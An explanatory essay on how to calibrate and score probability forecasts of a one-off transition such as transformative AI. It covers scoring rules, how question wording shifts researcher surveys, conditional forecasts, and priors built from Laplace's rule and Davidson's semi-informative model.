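# Calibrating confidence when forecasting a one-off technological transition with no clear base rate

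## What calibration means for an event that happens only once

A probabilistic forecast states how likely a future event is, as a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) or as a percentage. Weather services and insurers make these forecasts every day, and they can check them because rain and house fires happen repeatedly. Some technological changes happen only once. The main current example is transformative AI, meaning artificial intelligence that changes the world enough to begin a new era, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress.

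Suppose an official asks an adviser whether transformative AI will arrive within five years. The adviser has no earlier arrivals to count, but she can still give a probability, such as 30%. The official can then fairly ask what would make 30% a good or bad answer.

Her 30% is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability. Where past cases exist, a credence usually starts from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of an insurer who might estimate a driver's accident risk from all drivers in the same city, and then narrow the class by age or type of car. No rule determines the correct class, but for car accidents the choice matters little. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose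 it might shift the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred claims, about seventy should come true; if only fifty do, she is overconfident at that level. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950) sorted 85 rain forecasts into five bands by stated probability and counted how often rain followed. It rained no more than half the time in any band, even the one for forecasts of 80% and above, and he concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. Brier could draw this conclusion only because he had 85 cases. A single 70% forecast is compatible with the event happening or not happening, so its outcome can't show whether the forecaster is well calibrated.

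### Scoring a forecast

Brier also proposed a way to score forecasts one at a time and then average the results. In its usual modern form the Brier score is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If the adviser says 30% and transformative AI arrives in time, her score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. (Brier's original version added up the squared errors for both outcomes and ran from 0 to 2, so the same forecast would score 0.98 there.)

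The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For the same case it is ln 0.3 = −1.20, and scores closer to zero are better. The two scores differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 but a logarithmic score of minus infinity. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, avoided that result by resetting every forecast of 0 to 0.01 before taking logarithms.

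| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.01 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |

Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. If a person's true credence is *p* and she states *q*, her expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on what she states, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*, so she worsens her expected score if she raises the number to sound alarmed or lowers it to sound sober.

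A good score takes more than calibration. Brier printed a set of ten forecasts in which rain fell three times. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing which days would be wet, and would have scored 0.42 on Brier's original scale, where lower is better. The actual forecaster scored 0.19 by distinguishing the wet days from the dry ones. Tetlock and colleagues call this skill refinement and measure it separately from calibration.

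A single event gives very little to average, so its outcome tells the official only a little about which adviser to believe next time. Suppose the first adviser says 30%, a second says 60%, and the official trusts both equally. If transformative AI arrives within the five years, the official's trust should move from even odds to 2 to 1 in favour of the second adviser, who gave that outcome twice the probability. If it does not arrive, the odds should favour the first adviser by 0.7 to 0.4, or 1.75 to 1. If the two had instead given 30% and 60% on each of twenty separate questions, and twelve of the events happened, the odds would favour the second adviser by about 47 to 1.

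A single outcome does test an extreme forecast strongly if it is the outcome the forecast called very unlikely. If a third adviser had said 1%, the technology's arrival would favour the 60% forecaster over him by 60 to 1, while its absence would favour him by only about 2.5 to 1.

### Risk with known odds and deep uncertainty

Some people think no probability can answer the official's question. Scott Alexander, who defends giving one, describes their objection in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. They object that people usually use probabilities to describe outcomes from a well-behaved distribution, and a landing on Mars before 2050 does not seem to be such an outcome.

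The objection has a long history in economics. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probability judgements by how well people can group similar cases. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a fair die, and an insurer can work out the chance that a building will burn from records of similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because too few cases resemble his own, so he has to rely on an estimate. Knight called the first two cases "risk" and the manufacturer's "uncertainty".

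Keynes (1937) made a similar distinction in *The General Theory of Employment*. In his sense, roulette was not uncertain and the weather was only moderately so. He wrote "We simply do not know" about uncertain matters such as the prospect of a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention. The invention example is close to the official's question.

Neither economist concluded that people should refuse to answer. Keynes added that the need to act compels people to behave as if they had properly calculated the probabilities. Knight softened his own distinction in two ways. First, he argued that nothing in experience is absolutely unique, so a person can always form some class of similar cases by accepting a loose enough similarity. The difference between fire insurance and the manufacturer's estimate is therefore one of degree. Second, he held that when only one case is at issue, whether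 the odds are measurable makes no difference to conduct, since people treat an estimate much as they would treat any other odds. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, interprets Keynes as also seeing the difference as one of degree, with quantifiable risk as the special case.

The adviser can give the official a number to act on, but it is less objective than a fire insurer's. Knight thought it badly misleading to speak of an objective probability that such a judgement is correct, and he seems right, because nobody will discover in five years that the true chance had been 30%. Some people prefer to give a range for that reason.

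### What calibration could mean for a single event

Knight noticed that a unique decision about a factory can be grouped with the same man's other decisions, instead of with decisions about similar factories. On this view, the adviser's 30% belongs with all the other claims she has given about 30%. If roughly three in ten of those come true, the official knows how much to trust her 30%, even though transformative AI is on the list only once. This natural reading keeps the ordinary definition of calibration and treats calibration as a property of the forecaster.

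It is hard to decide which of a forecaster's judgements are comparable. Knight thought that people judge a man's foresight within a more or less defined field. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this, because skill at predicting elections gives no reason to expect skill at predicting alien landings. They regard human extinction caused by AI, their actual subject, as equally remote from anything forecasters have a record on.

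Narayanan and Kapoor add a statistical objection. If two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%, she will overstate rare dangers, some of them enormously. They calculate that an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing her score worse than the other forecaster on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing between one in a hundred and one in a million. It matters much less for the official, whose advisers disagree over 30% and 60%. Twenty good questions would help considerably in judging between them, but the official doesn't have twenty that resemble this one.

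We can also judge the adviser's credences without knowing any outcomes, by checking whether they are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, and whether they fit her evidence. Tetlock and colleagues give the rule for risk that accumulates. If an event has the same chance *f* each year, independently of other years, its chance over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war therefore compounds to 63.4% over a century. People who instead add or average the yearly chances get 100% or 1% respectively, and both answers are wrong.

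The official can apply this rule to the adviser's forecast. A 30% chance over five years corresponds to about 6.9% a year, and at that steady rate the chance over ten years is 51%. If the adviser instead says 35% for ten years, her two forecasts are consistent, but they imply an oddly low 7% chance of transformative AI in the second five years if it doesn't arrive in the first five. Unless she has a reason to expect that drop, such as a halt in investment, one of her two numbers is wrong.

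The official cannot tell which one from coherence, which is a weak test in general because two people can say 1% and 90% and both be coherent. Tetlock and colleagues also point out that errors can cancel, so someone who starts too high and then raises the figure too little over time may end up close to the truth.

It is harder for a forecaster to make her confidence fit the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecast needs a basis in past cases or in a trustworthy model of the process. They accept that forecasts of asteroid impacts have both, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the large ones that nobody has seen. They find neither for extinction by AI, and they call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their best evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters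 (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) spent months trying to persuade one another. The median probability they gave for AI causing extinction by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

That criticism applies only partly to forecasts of when a technology will arrive. Past inventions, spending and measured trends in AI performance are more direct evidence about arrival dates than about extinction. But people who share this evidence still disagree widely, so checking forecasts against it can rule some out but can't settle on one.

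### Whether skill on nearer questions carries over

The remaining option is to judge forecasters on earlier milestones towards the same transition. The tournament allows a first look, because 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Experts had given a 21.4% chance, and superforecasters 9.3%, to the scores that language models reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. For gold-medal-level performance in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

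Taken alone, the Olympiad result favours the experts' figure by a little under 4 to 1. The benchmark results also favour it, but they should not count as fully separate tests, since all these results reflect the same progress in language models. Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and experts forecasting within their own fields were about equally accurate. The organisers found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-run risk. One question still open is whether AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches skilled people at most cognitive work) will exist by 2030, as judged by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Superforecasters gave it a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

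Some evidence from outside AI suggests that forecasting skill can last over longer spans. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years about which states would declare nuclear weapons (made in 1988 and 1997) and which borders would change (made in 1997). Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat the other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in borders did not (0.097 against 0.092, a difference that chance could easily produce). Accuracy fell on both subjects as forecasts looked further ahead, and error grew about two and a half times as fast on borders. The samples were tiny, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers chose subjects that change slowly, unlike AI, to give long-range forecasts a reasonable chance of success.

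*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review that RAND published in April, starts from the fact that AGI forecasts have not resolved, so nobody has a track record on the event itself. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) Older predictions help little because most were informal and had vague targets. Open Philanthropy describes the same problem with historical long-range forecasts in general, where loose wording and missing data often make scoring impossible. The review cites Armstrong and Sotala's analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions, which could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

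Sarma and colleagues also doubt that calibration transfers from one kind of question to another. A forecaster may predict well whether a model will pass 90% on a named benchmark by a named year, but predict badly when AI will reach human-level general intelligence, which is further off and harder to define. The review finds no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers' knowledge of the subject above superforecasters' skill at forecasting, or the reverse. The benchmark results favour the researchers, but hardly by enough to settle the question. The official therefore cannot choose between advisers on their scores alone, and has to ask how each reached her number, beginning with what she took "transformative AI" to mean.

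## Defining the event and wording the question

Two advisers can give the official probabilities of 30% and 60% and still agree about the future if one is forecasting AI that has already transformed the economy and the other is forecasting AI that could do so once companies put it to use. A large survey of AI researchers shows that wording alone can move a forecast by decades. Clear definitions would not end every dispute, because even co-workers with similar training and the same data often disagree, as Sarma and colleagues note.

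### Two similar questions with answers 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. According to *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, told them only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and heard back from 15%. The team gave most questions to random subsets of the respondents, so groups that received different wordings should have held similar views on average.

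One group of 1,714 respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 gave dates for "full automation of labor", defined as when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The two events look almost identical, since occupations consist of tasks, but the pooled forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

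Both dates had changed considerably since the previous edition in 2022, when they were 2060 and 2164. In all three editions, the date for full automation was more than sixty years after the date for tasks. In the 2016 edition, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers put an even chance of full automation 122 years away.

Grace ran a fourth edition of the survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that its results were coming soon, but AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, had not posted them on its blog by May 2026. The published answers are three years old, so they are better evidence of how wording affects answers than of what researchers think now.

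Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences. Only the task question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents also had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of the hardest job first could easily lead them to give a later final date. The question's scope is also easy to misread. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the instructions excluded adoption.

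### Asking for a year or for a probability

The team also asked every timing question in two forms. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and named the year in which the chance would reach each one. The other half saw fixed years and gave a probability for each. The fixed-probability group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the fixed-year group put it 34 years away, although a person with one settled forecast would describe the same curve in either form.

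Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows the same effect in the raw answers. When respondents were asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, the median answer was 20. When they were asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years. For full automation of labour, the median respondent reached a 10% chance at 40 years in one format and at 50 years in the other.

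We can't yet check which format gives better forecasts, so a careful questioner will use both. Adamczewski also pools the task and occupation answers into a single median of 2073, partly because he found that people report the earlier task date far more often than the later occupation date. Pooling makes selective quotation harder, but it makes sense only if respondents had the same event in mind for both questions. Otherwise, 2073 isn't a forecast for either event.

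### Capability, deployment or social effect

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. A system might be able to do an accountant's work years before most firms use it, and the wider economy might not look different until years after that. A forecaster can therefore give a different date for each of the three without contradicting herself.

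The table lists six milestones in current use. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and Toby Ord is a philosopher who writes on existential risk. The expert panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute uses to collect monthly forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public.

| Milestone | When it arrives |
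|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (researcher survey) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour (researcher survey) | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply |
| AGI (expert panel, 2026) | A commercially available system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
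| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | The leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Transformative AI (Ord) | AI could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress |

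Small phrases in these definitions can matter a lot. "Every task" includes physical work, so slow progress in robotics would delay high-level machine intelligence even if AI had overtaken people at all office work. The panel's AGI definition excludes physical work and allows failure on a tenth of tasks. It also compares AI with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better tools. But the system has to be commercially available, so one that a laboratory keeps for its own use doesn't count.

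The panel's organisers themselves used two definitions of AGI. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the panel's eighth wave, uses the 90th-percentile definition, but a footnote defines AGI as outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best human is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, so anyone who quotes the footnote attaches the panel's dates to a different event.

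### Who judges that it has happened

People can still disagree about whether a particular system meets even a detailed definition. In the eighth wave, the institute therefore asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This gives the question a definite answer, but each forecaster must then predict her colleagues' judgments as well as the technology. If she expects the panel to be slow to agree, she should give a later date than she would for AGI itself.

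The institute mixed up these two predictions when it reported the results of an earlier question. In 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each one at that time as the best match for the world. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the text after outside readers objected. *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

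The share of people expected to choose an answer is different from the probability that most of them will choose it. Suppose one panelist is sure that exactly 23% will choose "rapid". Another sees a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone chooses "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. Under the institute's squared-error scoring, both should answer 23%, even though the first sees no chance of a majority for "rapid" and the second sees a 23% chance.

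The corrected sentence describes the question accurately, but some panelists may have understood the question differently. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. The phrase "best match" is also a problem because panelists couldn't choose "none of these". In the slow scenario, AI already handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Someone who expects much less than that would still have to choose "slow", so a high figure for "slow" doesn't mean that people expect the slow scenario itself.

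The institute had a good reason to involve the panel, since people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a forecast can't be scored without an agreed answer. The remedy is to ask the forecaster both how likely she thinks rapid progress is and how likely she thinks most of the panel is to choose "rapid". The first answer shows what she believes about AI, and anyone can score the second.

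### Whether the forecast allows for a slowdown

In 2026 the AI Futures Project realised that its forecasters had not agreed on what they were forecasting. Its supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for non-technical delays such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed no such delays. The group decided that its future forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It considers this more informative than guessing how likely each degree of slowdown is.

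Its dates are now conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities that hold if some stated condition is true. To get an unconditional forecast, which covers every way things could go, a forecaster weights each conditional probability by the chance of its condition and adds the results. Suppose the official's adviser gives transformative AI a 36% chance within five years if nobody deliberately slows development, and a 12% chance if somebody does. If she also thinks a slowdown is 25% likely, her unconditional forecast is 0.75 × 36% + 0.25 × 12% = 30%. A second adviser who says 36% because he assumes no slowdown may agree with her completely.

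Conditions can also hide in a headline. The panel's median date for AGI is 2050, but this is the date if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Taken together, these figures imply only a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' conditional probability reaches 75% in 2065, which makes 60% unconditionally, so the plain even-odds date lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This treats the separate medians as one person's forecast, which is only roughly right.)

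Conditional forecasts may be more useful to an official with a decision to make. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend asking how timelines shift under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that forecasters in the panel's ninth wave similarly considered dangers under specific scenarios of AI progress, which partly isolates the risk that rapid progress adds.

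The official still can't work out a policy's effect just by comparing two conditional forecasts. Governments are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing quickly, so the adviser's 12% partly reflects a world in which AI was already close. The gap between 36% and 12% may therefore understate how much a slowdown would delay AI. Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, because if a slowdown happens, nobody will learn whether 36% was a good answer.

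### How exact the threshold has to be

Ord thinks that vague terms such as AGI can still be useful. He compares forecasters to hikers looking up at a mountain whose peak rises through a cloud. No exact step takes them into the cloud, and once the mist begins they may disagree about whether they are inside it. But from the valley, the idea of being in the cloud is clear enough for them to plan ahead, for example by bringing a rope for the poor visibility. The concept of AGI becomes less useful as AGI gets closer, and Ord accepts that people can already debate whether current AI qualifies.

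For his own forecasts he prefers a later threshold, when AI dramatically changes civilisation, because many plans need to produce results before then. He offers three possible markers: AI would be able to seize control from humanity if its goals were misaligned, it has left 50% of people with no prospect of ever finding work again, or technology worldwide is advancing twice as fast because of it.

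One reader objected that these are three different events. AI might double the rate of progress and put half the workforce out of work years before it could take over, so a principled forecaster would need a separate probability distribution for each event. Another reader replied that the gap would be short. AI capable of the first two would probably also do AI research, perhaps making the conceptual work a hundred times faster. Ten years of human thinking about algorithms would then take about five weeks, and he expected that, after retraining, this would be enough to produce vastly superhuman systems.

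Which reader is right depends on how uneven AI's abilities will be. If AI can do most paid work under light supervision but remains poor at original research, the markers could be reached years apart. Shortages of new chips could also slow research that is otherwise automated. Neither reader has strong evidence, since nobody has observed an economy like that.

Ord's defence works for a forecast spread over several decades, where a gap of three or four years between markers changes little, but it works much less well for the official, who asked about five years. A third reader pointed out that the unemployment marker also needs more detail, because "50% of people" could mean half the world's population or half its labour force, and about a quarter of that labour force worked in farming in 2019.

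### A question the official can use

The official asked whether transformative AI would arrive within five years. If the decision depends on AI's effects on society, a better version would be: "On 31 December 2031, will at least 11 of 21 named judges agree that, during some twelve-month period since today, AI made worldwide technological progress at least twice as fast as its average pace from 2015 to 2024?" Technological progress has no single accepted measure, so the judges should publish the measures they will use before anyone forecasts. If the decision depends on AI's capabilities instead, the official can substitute the panel's AGI definition and keep the date and the judges.

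The adviser should first give the probability that the judges will say yes, allowing for any slowdown. She should then give that probability assuming no government or leading company deliberately delays AI development by more than six months. Separately, she should state how likely she thinks the doubling itself is, whatever the judges decide. Later, the official can reverse the first question and ask in which year the adviser's probability of a yes would reach 30%, supposing the judges met every December. If she first said 30% for 2031 and now answers 2036, her forecasts conflict and she needs to work out which one she believes.

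## Choosing a starting probability when there is no base rate

Once the question is worded, the adviser needs a prior, meaning the probability she holds before counting the evidence under discussion, which here is what AI systems can now do and how fast they are improving. An insurer would take the prior from a base rate, but the adviser has none, so she has to estimate hers from weaker evidence, such as how long people have been trying to create the technology and how long other ambitious projects took.

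### Treating ignorance as 50%

Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) gives the simplest rule, which is that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50% probability. His example is the claim that "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words he made up. The rule applies the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when nothing favours one over another. Each of *k* possibilities gets 1/*k*, so each answer to a yes-or-no question gets 1/2.

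A forecaster who gives every possibility an equal probability will get an estimate that depends on how she divides the possibilities. If she gives 50% to transformative AI arriving within five years because she doesn't know whether it will, she should also give 50% to its arriving within ten, which leaves no chance for years six to ten. If she instead divides the future into "within five years", "in five to fifty years", "later" and "never", the first gets 25%.

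Alexander recognizes this problem in other people's reasoning. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Someone lists a hundred things the aliens might do, notices that killing everyone is only one of them, and concludes that the danger is 1%. Adding more harmless outcomes to the list could bring the figure below 0.5%. Alexander objects that the items on such a list aren't equally specific or equally likely. The same objection applies to his own rule of starting at 50%, because "yes" and "no" aren't equally likely unless the words in the question mean nothing to us, and we know a fair amount about the subject of the official's question. His rule is more useful as a check on other people's reasoning, since anyone who gives a number other than 50% has to explain what they are relying on besides uncertainty.

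A puzzle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen shows that the problem arises even when the possibilities are listed carefully. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side shorter than half a metre. If every length is equally likely, the probability is 1/2. If every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8, because a half-metre cube has an eighth of the volume of a one-metre cube. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, holds that a rational credence should not change with irrelevant differences in how a situation is presented, and argues that a set of probabilities handles the puzzle better than a single number does. AI forecasters face the same choice between scales when they decide whether to spread their belief evenly over years or over amounts of computing power.

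Franklin argues in *Resurrecting Logical Probability* that some priors are more reasonable than others. He responds to puzzles about choosing priors partly by pointing out that they often have little effect on the conclusion, so disagreement about them doesn't matter much. This is much less true of an event that happens once than of a coin someone can toss a thousand times. He also argues that when people disagree about priors in real cases, they usually have different background information. This reply fits AI better, and it suggests including that information when setting the prior.

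### Counting the years of failure

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen on each of *N* days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any observations. The answer is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise if she adds two imaginary days to her record, one with a sunrise and one without.

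Davidson (2021) applied Laplace's rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. He treated every year since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, as a failed trial. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 1/66 probability of AGI in the next year and a 20% probability by the end of 2036.

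Davidson then rejected this result, because Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Someone using it in 1956 with one-year trials would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

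His solution was to keep the rule but choose a more sensible probability for the first trial, *p*. After *n* failed years, the chance of success within *m* more years is then

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1/*p* − 1).

The formula comes from adjusting Laplace's two imaginary observations. Davidson keeps the one imaginary success but uses 1/*p* − 1 imaginary failures, so that successes make up a fraction *p* of the total. After *n* real failures, the chance that the next year also fails is (*n* + 1/*p* − 1)/(*n* + 1/*p*). When we multiply these fractions for *m* consecutive years, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the formula.

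At the end of 2026, *n* is 70. Laplace's *p* of 1/2 then gives a 10/81, or 12%, chance of AGI in the next ten years, while a *p* of 1/300 gives 10/379, or 2.6%, so the choice of *p* matters a great deal. Before the first trial, a given *p* implies a 50% chance of success within 1/*p* − 1 trials. Choosing 1/300 therefore means that in 1956 one would have given AGI even odds of taking more than 299 years.

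Davidson chose *p* by looking at four reference classes.

| Reference class | What it suggests for *p* | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious view, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Weakly |
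| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class he listed 11 successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years. This list leaves out fields that failed, so his cautious estimate gives AGI only a 25% chance of arriving in the field's first century. The median alone would put AGI in about 2031, the year of the official's deadline.

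The second class guards against estimates that imply too many transformative technologies. Davidson supposed that scientists were working on ten such technologies in 2020 and expected fewer than 0.5 to arrive per decade on average, so *p* can't be large for all of them. The third rests on only two past transformations. The fourth has the best data, because AI Impacts recorded how long mathematical conjectures stay open, but Davidson doubted that solving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

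He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He called all of these arguments fairly weak and thought someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. In calendar years, his central *p* gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036, and the ends of his range give 1.5% and 8.9%.

The starting date makes less difference when each year is weighted by its technological progress. People have arguably wanted to automate their work since about 5000 BC, and counting every year since then equally would add thousands of failures and cut the central estimate to 0.22%. But equal weighting assumes that as much research was done in a Bronze Age year as in 1990. When Davidson weighted the years by technological progress, everything before 1956 came to only 139 trials, and the estimate was 3.1%.

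The formula also undermines the popular argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried to build it for decades and failed. With a *p* of 1/1000, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years would be 1.6% with no failures, and 64 failures only reduce it to 1.5%. Nearly all the scepticism comes from *p*, which reflects an expectation, held before anyone had tried to build AGI, that it would take many centuries. Past failure does greatly lower the estimate of someone who began as an optimist. By Davidson's reckoning, it can bring her probability of AGI by 2036 down to roughly 5%, but not to 1%.

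A more basic objection is that building AGI isn't a series of yearly trials with the same chance of success. One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the model from the research group Epoch AI, argued that the "first trial" isn't clearly defined and can't have a sensible probability. Davidson agrees that a constant yearly chance is unrealistic, and he tried models in which AGI needs several separate achievements. When he kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same, needing two achievements raised the central estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and needing a hundred raised it to 6.9%, because success becomes less likely in the early years and more likely later.

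These models don't specify how many achievements are still missing. If a forecaster knows that three are missing, that 64 years of effort have failed to produce any of them, and that they are independent, the 20% from Laplace's rule falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Independence is a strong assumption, since an advance that supplies one missing ability often helps with the others. Still, a forecaster with a good list of what is missing has better information than this formula takes into account.

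### Counting research or computing power instead

A trial can be a unit other than a year, such as a doubling of the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Suppose that power has doubled 20 times so far and will double five more times in the next ten years. With *p* at 1/2, the formula gives 5/(20 + 5 + 1), or 19%, compared with 12% when we count years. The estimate rises because the next decade would contain a fifth of all the doublings up to its end but only an eighth of the years.

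A forecaster who changes the unit must also change *p*. If she chose 1/300 per year, that implies a median wait of 299 years. At 3.5 years per doubling, the average so far in this example, that is about 85 doublings, so her new *p* should be about 1/86. This gives her 4.5% for the next ten years, still well above the 2.6% she got from counting years.

Davidson made a similar conversion but compared AI with research in general. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year for two decades, while the effective number of American researchers grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. When he counted each 1% increase in total research effort as a trial, his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. The estimate rose to 15%, with a range of 2% to 25%, when he instead counted each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest system.

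He then combined the three versions, gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and shifted weight away from the versions that gave the highest probability of AGI existing by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He also calculated in advance that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had still not arrived by 2025.

The researcher Carl Shulman made a bolder argument from the same trend on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. He said that the computation a fruit fly's brain does in a minute is probably too little for AGI, and that enough computation to repeat evolution by brute force is very probably sufficient. Because he knows little about where the threshold lies between these limits, he would spread his probability fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) that separate them.

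The computing power used in AI has grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since 1952. A little more than half of those orders of magnitude took the 58 years to 2010, and the rest took little more than a decade. Shulman expected the current scale-up to cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude in ten years or so. Someone who began by spreading her probability evenly across orders of magnitude should then put about half of it on AGI arriving during the scale-up, provided AGI can be built at all.

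Davidson's inputs show how sensitive this is to spending. The language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020 and cost around $4.6 million. His colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated that evolution took 10⁴¹ operations, which is 17.5 orders of magnitude more. Davidson expected cheaper computing to cover two of these orders by 2036. Including those two, a largest training run costing $100 million in 2036 would cover 3.3 orders, or 19% of the distance, and one costing $100 billion would cover 6.3, or 36%. Either figure should be a little lower as a probability, because AGI might be impossible or need even more computing power than evolution did.

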